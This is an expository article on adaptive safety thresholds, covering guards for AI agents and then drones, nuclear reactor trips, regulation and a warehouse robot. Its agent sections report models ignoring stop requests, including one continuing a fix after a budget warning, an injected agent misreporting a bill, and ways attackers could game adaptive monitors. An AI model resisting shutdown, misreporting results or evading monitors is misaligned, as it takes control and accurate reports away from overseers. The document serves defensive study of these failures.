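In a live test with 48 unsafe and 52 harmless tasks, DreamGuard kept the agent safe in 35 of the unsafe tasks, up from 9 without a guard. The agent completed 47 of the harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without a guard. With the next best guard, the agent stayed safe in 32 unsafe tasks and also completed 47 harmless ones. DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per call.

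The attacks came from existing benchmarks and were not designed with knowledge of DreamGuard. An attacker who knew the rule could wait for old evidence to fade. At the slowest fading rate tested, the first average keeps only 11% of an early warning sign after ten quiet steps. The second average drops it after at most four steps. DreamGuard's memory of the run may last longer than either average, but an attacker who spread the risky steps far apart would test whether it does.

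### RiskGate and limits that only tighten

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a system called RiskGate that adapts its thresholds as well as its scores. It allows an action only if

estimated ability to act correctly ≥ estimated hidden risk + safety margin.

Hidden risk includes changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups of people, and suspicious patterns across several actions. For example, a single transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to avoid a reporting limit. RiskGate measures changes in behaviour by comparing recent actions with those from a reference period. It also learns by trial which threshold best balances false alarms against missed problems, so an attacker may be able to poison this threshold like other learned thresholds.

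Marín and Chaudhary argue that an attacker could provoke such a system into relaxing its limits. RiskGate's component that adjusts the controls during operation may therefore only leave them unchanged, tighten them or stop the agent. The paper proves that this component always has a permitted move, which follows easily because stopping is always permitted.

A limit that can only tighten makes it easier for an attacker to force the agent to stop. If each false alarm tightens the limit by 10%, seven of them cut it by more than half. An attacker who can provoke false alarms can continue until the agent can do almost nothing. Somebody then has to loosen the limit, and an attacker may try to influence that decision too.

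The learning rule may also work against the paper's cautious aims. It gives a penalty of 2 for a false positive and 1 for a false negative. If those terms have their usual meanings, the rule penalizes false alarms more than missed problems, so the system would learn to be less sensitive.

Marín and Chaudhary checked their design, RiskGate, against a list of documented agent failures and worked through two attack scenarios on paper. They argue for limits that only tighten, but leave quantitative experiments to later work. They therefore have not measured the rate of false alarms or the share of attacks stopped, whether or not the attacker knows the rule.

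### RATION and a limit that grows when it fires

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach and loosens a threshold each time it fires. Before a task begins, RATION assigns the user's request to a category and looks up how similar past tasks went. It then limits three running totals: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Each limit is normally the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs, so roughly one harmless run in twenty would exceed it.

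When a call would take a total past its limit, the monitor holds the call and asks the agent to reread the user's request. The agent can drop the call or propose it again. To avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly at the same level of activity, the monitor also multiplies the limit by 1.5. After *k* interventions, a limit that started at 100 has become

100 × 1.5ᵏ.

The threshold rises by half after each intervention, reaching 150 after the first, about 759 after the fifth and nearly 13,000 after the twelfth. Du and colleagues describe no upper limit. The pause gives a confused agent a chance to correct itself, but an agent following an attacker's instructions can propose the same call again.

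Other limits stay fixed for the whole task, and the monitor blocks any call that breaks them. Some come from the user's request, such as a named email recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three emails. Another is a list of permitted tools, based on the tools used in similar tasks. These limits cap the damage only where they apply. Du and colleagues give the example of a false log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. If the restart tool is on the list and the user has set no maximum, only the growing limit restricts the number of restarts. If that limit started at 10, it would allow 75 restarts after five interventions.

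The tests covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or file. Du and colleagues switched on RATION's rules one group at a time. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved their goal on the AgentDyn benchmark and on the telecom tasks in the DTap benchmark.

| Rules in force | AgentDyn | DTap telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
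| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus growing limits | 1.4% | 6.4% |

The fixed limits provided most of the protection. The growing limits stopped some further attacks on AgentDyn, but they also reduced the share of users' tasks the agent completed while under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecom tasks, they stopped no further attacks, though the agent completed slightly more tasks. Moving the starting point from the 95th percentile to the 80th or to the highest past value changed the success rate by less than half a percentage point on either benchmark.

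The choice of model also affects how informative these figures are. The researchers used the older GPT-4.1 on AgentDyn because the newer GPT-5.4 resisted every attack there even without a defence. On DTap, where GPT-5.4 was still vulnerable, the full system cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% across all subject areas.

Du and colleagues also tested RATION against attackers who knew how it worked; none of the other systems was tested this way. Two automated attackers received a description of the defence and feedback from up to 200 attempts per telecom task. They succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of cases. Every success came from altering the agent's tool descriptions, which the researchers had assumed attackers could not change. In one case, the attacker added a false billing rule, and the agent told the user that a bill of $75.89 was $80. When the researchers restored the genuine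 descriptions before each run and let the attackers try again, each succeeded in 1.2% of cases.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether the growing limit is safe, because the paper reports no separate test of an attacker who repeatedly triggers the limit to raise it. An attacker who wants a false bill needs only one or two calls, so has no reason to raise the limit. A proper test would give the attacker a goal that requires many calls, such as keeping a service offline by repeatedly restarting it.

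The clearest evidence for running totals comes from a test without an attacker. Du and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks in which the requested web page did not exist. Without a defence, the agent went beyond the user's request in 10 of them, mostly by probing other addresses on the site, but with RATION it did so in none. The researchers credit the running totals, although the fixed rules were also in force and may have helped.

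### Whether the agent stops when told to

A trigger works only if the agent stops when the trigger fires. The software around the model can block further calls, or it can send the model a message telling it to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) measured how often models obey such a message.

Researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, added a stop request and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or have the software check the request's digital signature. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The recordings came from two programming benchmarks and a collection of real developers' sessions.

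On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on the developers' sessions, but the rates differed widely between models. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another where they planted a stop request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, so a model that stopped had let an outsider halt its work. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

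| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

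Most models that readily obeyed genuine stop requests without a signature check were also easy to stop with planted ones. An attacker who can put text where such an agent will read it can therefore force a stop without tampering with the monitor. Models that ignored planted requests, such as Qwen and Fable 5, also ignored many genuine ones. Adding a signature check made most models much more likely to obey a genuine request. The tests with planted requests did not include the check, so they don't show how much it helps against them.

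Doubt about who sent the request explains only part of the failure to stop. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of noncompliant responses came after the software had confirmed the signature. Some models cited unfinished work, and others misread the purpose of the request. After a warning that it had nearly used up its token budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

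Noncompliance can also be hard to notice. In the tests without a signature check, 77% of noncompliant responses contained neither a refusal nor a request for delay, and the model continued with the task. A monitor that detects only explicit refusals would miss most noncompliant responses in these tests.

The compliance rates may be too favourable if models behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models rated how much the conversations looked like an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave the benchmark conversations average scores of 0.95 and 0.98. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine conversations, so these sessions are probably the more realistic test. ShutdownMod also leaves out agents that try to prevent a stop request from being sent.

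### Enforcement outside the model

RATION's monitor sits between the agent and its tools. When a call breaks a fixed rule, the software does not run it, whatever the model replies. ShutdownMod's benchmark tests worked similarly. The researchers' software ran none of the commands that models proposed after the stop request, so the models' refusals to stop had no effect on any real system.

Suppose a monitor recognises 90% of dangerous runs. If the surrounding software then blocks all further calls, it stops 90% of dangerous runs. If it only tells the model to stop, and the model ignores 11.7% of such messages, it stops about 79%. The 79% figure could be lower in a real attack, because ShutdownMod's main tests used ordinary programming work, and an agent that is already following an attacker's instructions may be less willing to stop.

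Outside enforcement also lets developers keep the stop signal separate from the text that the agent reads. The software can check the signal's signature itself and ignore any stop request in a file or on a web page, though the model might still stop working on its own after reading one.

This kind of monitor controls only what passes through it. It could not have corrected the false $80 bill, because the agent made a legitimate call and then misreported the result. It also needs tools with a clear structure, such as a payment tool with a recipient and an amount that the monitor can compare with fixed limits. A tool that accepts any command as free text has no such fields, so the monitor must rely more on a risk score that an attacker may be able to influence.

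## Predictability, testing and certification

Operators need to predict when a trigger will fire, testers need to check enough cases to trust it, and regulators need evidence that stays valid after approval. A threshold that changes during operation can serve one of these needs well and another badly. For example, a pilot can easily follow a limit that depends on distance, but testers have to check it at many distances.

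| | Fixed threshold | State-dependent threshold | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an operator foresee the trigger? | Yes, from one number | Yes, with a suitable display | Only by knowing the data it has learned from |
| Can tests cover it? | A few tests around the limit | Many combinations of inputs | Combinations of inputs, multiplied by possible histories |
| Can a regulator accept the evidence? | Routinely | Yes, with an approved formula | Usually only for changes planned in advance |

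### What an operator can foresee

The example drone uses 2% of its charge a minute. If it has 60% left and a fixed limit of 25%, it will turn back in 17.5 minutes, wherever it goes.

With the distance formula, the limit is 14% when the drone is 600 metres from home, so a pilot might expect another 23 minutes before it turns back. That is correct if the drone circles at that distance. If it flies straight out, the charge falls by 2 percentage points a minute while the limit rises by 2, and they meet at 37% after 11.5 minutes. Few pilots would work this out in flight, so the display should show the time left before the turn as well as the charge.

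The learned limit depends on each drone's own past returns, so two identical drones flying side by side with 25% battery left can behave differently. One has only made short flights, so its limit is 18% and it carries on. The other once used 32% returning from 9 kilometres away, so with the 10% reserve its limit is 42% and it has already turned back. A display can show today's limit, but someone planning next week's flights can't be sure what the limit will be then, because every return in between may change it.

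A well-informed attacker already knows how the threshold works, so there is little reason to hide it from operators unless it is randomised. Operators can see each randomly drawn value if the attacker cannot access their display, but they still have to plan flights for the most cautious limit that might be drawn.

### Counting test cases

Engineers can test a fixed threshold on one quantity with readings just below, at and just above the limit. A computed limit needs tests across combinations of all its inputs. With five inputs and ten values of each, there are 100,000 combinations. A simulator that runs one test per second would finish in about 28 hours, but ten-minute test flights would take almost two years of continuous flying.

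If the limit also depends on the previous set of inputs, there are 100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion cases, and simulating them all would take 317 years. Each additional earlier set of inputs multiplies the number of cases by another 100,000.

The number of combinations grows less if the monitor stores only a summary of its history. The drone's learned limit depends only on the largest of twenty past returns. If that figure has ten levels, 100,000 combinations become a million. Engineers can test each case by writing the stored figure directly into the monitor. These tests check how the drone behaves at each limit, but not whether the learning rule sets the right limit. Because poisoning exploits the learning rule, testers also need long sequences of data, including hostile ones.

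Splitting the monitor can reduce the number of cases to test. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, favour several simple monitors over one "mother of all" monitor, partly because simple ones are easier to verify. If one monitor uses two of the five inputs and another uses the other three, there are 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 combinations instead of 100,000. This works only if the dangers can be judged separately too. Worn brakes and a wet floor, for example, are much worse together, so the same monitor has to consider both. Engineers also have to test what happens when the monitors disagree.

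Designers can also replace a formula with a short table. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, give an example from an aviation standard for systems that keep drones clear of other aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their own position by radio, and an attacker can broadcast a false one. A monitor therefore compares the broadcast with the drone's own measurement. The two directions may differ by

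largest bearing error = arctan(*e* / (range − *e*)),

where *e* is the largest acceptable position error, 0.2 nautical miles. The standard turns this curve into six limits, including 0.8 degrees beyond 14 nautical miles, 6.3 degrees between 2 and 5, and 14 degrees between 1 and 2. Testers can check all six and the boundaries between them.

An attacker can place a false position further to one side under the table than under the formula. Just inside 2 nautical miles, the table allows 14 degrees, or almost half a nautical mile, while the formula allows about 6.3 degrees, or about 0.2 nautical miles.

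### Counting trials without a failure

Testing every combination is one approach. Another is to run many realistic trials and estimate how often the trigger fails. If it fails with probability *p* each time the system needs it, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, engineers need

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

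Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 independent trials if none fail, and about 47,400 if one does. For systems that act only on occasional demands, one in 10,000 is the boundary between the two highest safety levels in IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems.

If each trial is a ten-minute flight, 30,000 trials take 5,000 hours, or 208 days of continuous flying. A threshold that changed every day would change more than 200 times before engineers finished testing its first value.

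Old trials can remain valid after the threshold changes. If the drone got home in 30,000 trials with a limit of 25%, it would also have got home with a limit of 30%, because it would have turned back sooner. Testers can therefore reuse the trials as evidence about missed dangers for any higher limit, but not for a lower one. They still have to measure false alarms again at the higher limit. For a limit that moves between 20% and 40%, they can test for missed dangers at 20% and for false alarms at 40%. This shortcut fails where acting early can cause harm, as when a car brakes suddenly on a motorway.

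Drone regulators and manufacturers face the same problem with other design changes. *Revision of F3478-20 Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability* (2025), a project of the standards organisation ASTM International, aims to refine the testing that low-risk drones need after a design change.

Trials are also weak evidence that a trigger will withstand an attacker. Suppose a trigger fails for one of its 100,000 combinations of inputs. If each trial uses a random combination, 30,000 trials have only a 26% chance of including the faulty one. The trigger's failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would meet the target of 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who found the faulty combination could make the trigger fail every time.

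### Proof over a range of thresholds

A mathematical proof can cover every threshold in a range at once. The example warehouse vehicle never needs more than 3.75 metres to stop, the distance at its top speed of 3 metres per second. If the monitor may use any limit from 3.75 to 10 metres, then

limit − stopping distance ≥ 3.75 − 3.75 = 0

for every permitted speed and every permitted limit. The proof covers infinitely many combinations and doesn't depend on how the system chooses the limit. It holds for a learned limit, a random one, or one that an attacker has pushed to the end of the range. It also holds if the limit changes while the vehicle approaches, because the trigger fires at 3.75 metres at the latest.

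A fixed limit of 3.75 metres is already safe for this vehicle, so adapting the limit within the range can only make the vehicle more cautious. To reduce needless stops, designers have to let the lower end of the range vary with speed, and the proof then depends on the speed reading being correct.

Software can construct such proofs for more complicated systems, as it did for Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot. But a proof is only reliable if its equations describe the system accurately, and the real robot sometimes left its permitted path because it didn't behave as the equations predicted.

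With a proof, engineers can test the assumptions that all the thresholds share, such as the reaction time and the braking rate, instead of repeating 30,000 trials for each threshold. They also have to verify the code that keeps the limit within its range, since the proof depends on it.

### ASTM F3269 and the monitor's assurance level

Aviation has its own standard for runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, applies mainly to drones with software that is too complex to certify in the usual way. It surrounds this "complex function" with four kinds of trusted component:

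- an input manager, which checks data before the other components use them
- a safety monitor, which decides when to switch
- a switch, which ensures that only one source is in control
- one or more recovery functions, which are the fallbacks

The standard distinguishes predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from the safety-monitor trigger threshold, which lies inside them. For the warehouse vehicle, the bound would be contact with the obstacle and the trigger threshold would be 3.75 metres. Crossing the threshold starts the fallback. If the vehicle still crosses the bound, the safety system has failed. Designers have to measure every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and make the gap between the threshold and the bound large enough to allow for them.

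They also have to work out the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect the danger and a fallback can deal with it. The aircraft is not allowed to rely on the system outside those conditions. A dynamic threshold therefore needs a suitable fallback at every value it can take.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) is a marked-up comparison of the standard's two editions. The 2017 definition described trigger thresholds as "soft limits" set by the manufacturer and did not mention changing them in flight. The 2021 edition allows both the threshold and the bounds to be "static or dynamic", but warns that dynamic ones need continual recomputation, may be imprecise and may need an extra safety margin. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active and shows no later one.

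Under the 2021 definition, the threshold also "is determined during design". A formula clearly qualifies, because its designers choose it before the aircraft flies, even though its result changes. A learned threshold is a less clear case, because its designers choose the learning rule before the data that determine the limit exist. An applicant could argue that a learned threshold with proven bounds qualifies, but a regulator would not have to agree.

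The monitor's required assurance level is a bigger obstacle. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write in *ASTM F3269* that the trusted components need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If that function's failure could cause a fatal crash, the monitor, switch and fallback all need level A, the strictest in aviation. Torens and colleagues similarly conclude that runtime assurance can lower the level required of the complex function but not of the monitor. Runtime assurance therefore moves most of the certification work to the monitor and the switching logic.

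A formula for the threshold adds some code and inputs to the part that needs level A, while a learned threshold adds a learning algorithm and its data. Runtime assurance is meant to keep that kind of software outside the trusted part. The standard allows more learning in the complex function itself. One of its examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a fixed safety system around it and a human pilot as a second backup. Designers can also upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

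The standard offers limited protection against false readings. It requires the input manager to check that data are within their permitted ranges and consistent with each other. These checks catch many faults, but a stealthy attacker chooses false values that pass both.

### A computed limit in nuclear reactors

Nuclear power plants have used computed safety limits for decades. In a pressurised-water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. If the fuel gets too hot for the conditions, a film of steam can form on its surface and insulate it from the water, making it even hotter. The overtemperature trip shuts the reactor down before this happens.

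Its measured quantity is ΔT, the difference between the temperatures of the water leaving and entering the reactor, which is roughly proportional to power. Leaving out the terms that correct for delays,

limit = ΔT at full power × [*K*₁ − *K*₂ (*T* − *T*′) + *K*₃ (*P* − *P*′) − *f*(Δ*I*)].

*T* is the average water temperature, *P* is the pressure, and *T*′ and *P*′ are their normal values. The last term lowers the limit when the upper and lower halves of the core produce very different amounts of power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes the full formula in its model licence conditions for reactors designed by Westinghouse.

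For example, suppose *K*₁ is 1.2, *K*₂ is 0.0222 per degree Fahrenheit and *K*₃ is 0.001 per pound per square inch. In normal conditions, with power evenly distributed, the limit is 120% of the full-power ΔT. If the water is 5 degrees hotter than normal and the pressure 50 pounds per square inch lower, the limit falls to

1.2 − 0.111 − 0.05 = 1.039, or about 104%.

The legal basis is a federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, which requires reactor licences to include settings for automatic protective devices. Where a variable has a safety limit, its setting must make the device act before the reactor exceeds that limit. The regulation doesn't require the setting to be a constant, and in this case the licence conditions contain a formula.

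Westinghouse submitted its justification to the NRC in 1977, and the NRC accepted it in 1986. The published version, *Design Bases for the Thermal Overpower ΔT and Thermal Overtemperature ΔT Trip* (Ellenberger, Chen and colleagues, 1977), includes the NRC's evaluation. One criterion was at least a 95% probability, with 95% confidence, that the insulating film would not form on the most exposed fuel rod. Showing this by trials alone would take 59 successes in a row, far fewer than 30,000. But the criterion applies to the most exposed rod during a disturbance, and the analysis also allows for measurement errors.

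Westinghouse calculated the limits for a set of unfavourable power distributions, then compared the results with detailed simulations of five kinds of disturbance. The simplified method was more cautious than the simulations. The NRC accepted it without trying to test every combination of inputs. The approval applied to plants that control the distribution of power in a particular way, and it required a fresh evaluation of the assumed distributions whenever a change to the plant could affect them.

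The constants can differ between fuel loads. The NRC's model conditions put them in a separate document, the core operating limits report, while the formula stays in the licence conditions. Under the same model conditions, operators check the detectors that measure the power distribution against others inside the core, typically after every 31 days' worth of full-power operation, and adjust them if the difference is 3% or more.

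### An error that lasted eight years

The trip has also failed in a way that a fixed threshold could not. In July 1991, engineers preparing the trip for new fuel at the McGuire plant in North Carolina found that an amplifier in its circuit was set too high. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-52* (1991), the circuit should have responded to average temperatures from 530 to 630 degrees Fahrenheit, but its output stopped changing at about 597 degrees. Above that temperature, the limit no longer fell as the water got hotter.

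Once temperatures had settled at 607 degrees, ten degrees above that point, the limit would have been too high by 0.0222 × 10 = 0.222, or 22% of the full-power ΔT. A check at normal operating temperature would probably have missed the error.

The error dated from 1983, when the operator changed to a different fuel and raised *K*₂ from 0.0133 to 0.0222. The operator scaled the circuit incorrectly, although the formula and the new constant were correct. The same company's Catawba plant had a similar error, and another company soon found similar settings at its Braidwood and Byron plants. The trip normally needs at least two measurement channels to agree, but this does not help if all the channels have the same wrong setting.

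The precedent therefore shows that regulators can approve a computed limit that changes continuously, but every change to the formula's constants needs tests across the whole range of inputs. In this case, the people responsible missed the effect of one change for eight years, whereas a learned threshold could change its own settings every day.

Changing the inputs also requires new analysis. Westinghouse's *Bases of Digital Overpower and Overtemperature Delta-T (OPΔT/OTΔT) Reactor Trips* covers a digital version for its newer AP1000 reactor. This version bases the overtemperature limit on the temperature of the water entering the core instead of the average temperature.

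### Rules for changes after approval

Laws and standards often treat a change more leniently if the manufacturer described and tested it in advance. These rules matter more for learned thresholds than for thresholds calculated by a formula, which cause few difficulties because the code and constants stay the same while the result changes.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, requires engineers to analyse the impact of any change to safety software and then repeat the development steps it affects. A threshold retrained every night would be hard to fit into this process. At all but the lowest of its four safety levels, the standard also advises against software that reconfigures itself during operation and against using AI to correct faults. Designers who use either technique at those levels have to justify it.

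The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval, but not models that learn during operation. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

The EU AI Act generally requires a new assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. But if a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider defined in the original assessment and documentation don't count as substantial modifications. A provider could therefore seek approval for a learning rule and the range of thresholds it may produce. The Act also requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate.

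The EU AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act would not normally cover a simple distance formula. It might cover a learned threshold, and its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in water or electricity supply.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, including water and electricity supply. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

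The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about safety functions. Manufacturers have to define the limits of these functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An independent body has to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A learned threshold can still be lawful, but its manufacturer has to show that it stays safe however learning changes it.

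Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. For AI devices, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024 and updated in August 2025, covers changes the software makes automatically as well as those people make.

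A plan for a hypothetical hospital monitor might let its alarm limit move within a fixed range, as long as the new limit misses no more emergencies than the old one on a protected set of recordings. The range restricts what a poisoning attack can achieve. The test on recordings offers less protection, because a poisoned update may perform well on ordinary data, as in the water-plant experiments by Kravchik and colleagues. A plan for a device that might face attackers should therefore include tests with hostile data.

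### When a frozen limit becomes unsafe

If a limit stays fixed after approval, the trial results still apply to the limit in use. Operators have only one number to learn, and poisoned data cannot change it. After an accident, investigators know which limit applied. With a learned threshold, they would need a complete record of its updates to find out.

However, the trials tested the limit on a particular machine in particular conditions, and those can change while the limit stays the same. If the warehouse vehicle's brakes wear until they slow it at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. With its limit still fixed at 3.75 metres, it hits the obstacle at 1.5 metres per second, so the evidence from the trials no longer applies.

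People can deal with slow changes like this. If the brakes steadily lose a quarter of their strength over two years, the stopping distance grows by at most about 12 centimetres in any three months. Engineers could measure the brakes every three months, reset the limit and add a 12-centimetre margin. The vehicle would then have a fixed, checked threshold between inspections. Reactor operators do something similar when they recalculate the trip's constants for new fuel.

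A floor can get wet within minutes, which is too fast for quarterly inspections to keep up with. Designers can set a fixed limit of 6 metres, the stopping distance on a wet floor, and accept more needless stops on dry floors, or they can measure the floor's grip and include it in the formula for the limit. The case for a learned threshold is stronger when conditions change too fast for people to approve each new limit, nobody can write a reliable formula, and a limit set for the worst case would make the system useless.

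## Designing a trigger that adapts within fixed limits

A designer can layer fixed and dynamic thresholds so that a failure in one does limited damage. The first layer is a fixed limit, the least cautious setting the system will ever use. A formula adds caution when current conditions call for it, and a learning rule may add more but never remove any.

### From hazards to triggers

Designers should work back from the possible harm to the quantities worth monitoring. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for this. Designers first describe where the system will operate, then identify hazardous scenarios, decide how the system must behave to avoid them, and turn the required behaviour into requirements for the system's parts. They also plan for the system operating outside its intended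 conditions.

The next step is to put a trigger before each hazard. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* starts from a risk analysis, finds the transitions that lead to a catastrophe and places a safety margin before each one. Sometimes no margin is possible. For example, a distance limit won't help if a person can step out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead of a fast robot, so the robot has to slow down before it gets near the shelf. *SMOF*, a framework tested on an industrial mobile robot that works alongside people, uses formal verification to generate such safety rules automatically.

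Designers then choose measurements that an adversary can't easily influence and a response that is safe in itself. They should decide how much the threshold may change only after making these choices, because the answer depends on how far they can trust the measurements and how much harm a needless response does.

A trigger can change a system's commands instead of stopping it completely. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that edits a car's commands to keep it more than 10 metres behind the car in front. In the paper's example, the layer delays one acceleration command by 0.29 seconds, blocks a later one, and inserts a command to slow down when the gap keeps shrinking. Without the layer, the same commands bring the car too close.

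### Three layers for a warehouse robot

A hypothetical warehouse robot has the same top speed (3 metres per second), braking rate (2 metres per second squared) and delay before the brakes engage (half a second) as the earlier vehicle. It never has to drive within 1 metre of anything.

A laser scanner measures distance. One sensor on the wheels and another facing the floor measure speed. All three connect directly to a separate safety controller, which ignores the robot's map and messages from the warehouse network. When the trigger fires, the controller cuts the motor's power at once, so a hijacked planner can't make the robot speed up while the brakes engage.

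The robot brakes when an obstacle is closer than

limit = the larger of 1 m and 0.5*v* + *v*²/4 + 0.25 + *E* × (*v*/3)².

**The fixed layer** consists of the 1-metre minimum and a speed cap of 3 metres per second. Nothing can change these limits while the robot is in service. The minimum alone gives the robot enough room to stop from speeds up to 1 metre per second.

**The state-dependent layer** is the stopping distance plus 0.25 metres to allow for scanner error and the fiftieth of a second between checks. The controller uses the higher of the two speed readings as the speed, *v*. The limit is 1 metre at 1 metre per second and 4 metres at 3 metres per second.

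**The learned layer** sets *E*, the extra distance needed at full speed when recent routine stops show that the brakes are getting weaker. *E* ranges from 0 to 0.75 metres, with the maximum matching brakes that have lost a quarter of their strength and need replacing. Because *E* is never negative, no run of good stops can reduce the limit at full speed below 4 metres.

The maximum rate of change should be based on the physical change that the layer is meant to track. Brakes that lose a quarter of their strength over two years add about a centimetre a week to the stopping distance. A maximum of 5 centimetres a week lets *E* keep up with brakes that wear several times faster than that, and at that rate *E* takes 15 weeks to cross its range.

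A faster change probably has a cause other than wear, such as a wet floor, a broken brake or an attack, so the robot shouldn't learn from it without alerting anyone. If one routine stop shows much weaker braking than expected, the robot slows to 1 metre per second, brakes for anything within 1.25 metres and calls a person. At that speed, 1.25 metres is enough to stop in even if the braking rate has halved.

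The robot changes *E* only between shifts, so everyone knows which value applies during a shift. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a similar rule for a monitor that checks whether a learned safety function still holds. The function changes only between runs, which keeps the chance of a false alarm during a run below a chosen level, no matter when the run ends. At a level of 5%, a robot working 21 shifts a week would average at most about one false alarm a week.

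### Missing inputs, relaxations and records

If the scanner or either speed sensor stops reporting, the robot stops. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, the absence or failure of a protective device's component must stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting. If the stored value of *E* is missing or damaged, the controller uses 0.75 metres.

A relaxation is any change that makes the robot brake later or less firmly for the same speed and distance. Lowering *E* and switching off a sensor both count. A limit that shrinks because the robot has slowed down doesn't, since the formula already adjusts the limit for speed. The robot must not relax anything by itself. To lower *E*, a maintenance engineer measures the brakes with a separate instrument while the robot is parked, and a second person who isn't responsible for delivery targets approves the new value. Changes to the formula or the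 fixed layer go back to the manufacturer for a new safety assessment.

The regulation also allows protective devices to be adjusted only by an intentional action, so a manufacturer might have to argue that automatic tightening complies. More rules may follow. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece by trade unionists in Social Europe, reports that the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.

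The same piece describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, leaving no record of why. The robot's controller should therefore log both speed readings, the distance, *E* and the reason for every stop, along with the software version and the name of anyone who approved a relaxation. The regulation requires a log of interventions and safety-software versions covering five years and, for machines with self-evolving behaviour, one year of data on safety decisions. Keeping the decision data for two years would be better here, because a slow manipulation of *E* might only show up in data covering the whole life of a set of brakes.

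### The robot under four attacks

A stealthy attacker who has taken over the planner drives the robot at a shelf at full speed. The formula makes the robot brake 4 metres from the shelf, and it stops in time. If the attacker has also wetted the floor and halved the grip, the robot hits the shelf at 2 metres per second, because it detects the reduced grip only when it brakes. A short brake test at the start of each aisle would reduce this risk. The trigger also doesn't prevent harm that involves no collision, such as parking in front of a fire exit.

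An attacker on the network can't change the threshold formula, because the controller accepts no new constants in service. The weak point is *E*. Suppose the brakes have worn to 1.5 metres per second squared and the attacker resets *E* from 0.75 to 0. The limit is still 4 metres, which looks normal, but the robot now hits obstacles at 1.2 metres per second. Erasing *E* therefore needs the same authority as any other relaxation.

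**Corrupting the inputs.** If the attacker makes one speed sensor report 1 metre per second when the true speed is 3, the controller uses the other reading and the robot stops in time. If the attacker falsifies both readings, the limit falls to 1 metre and the robot hits the obstacle at full speed despite the fixed layer.

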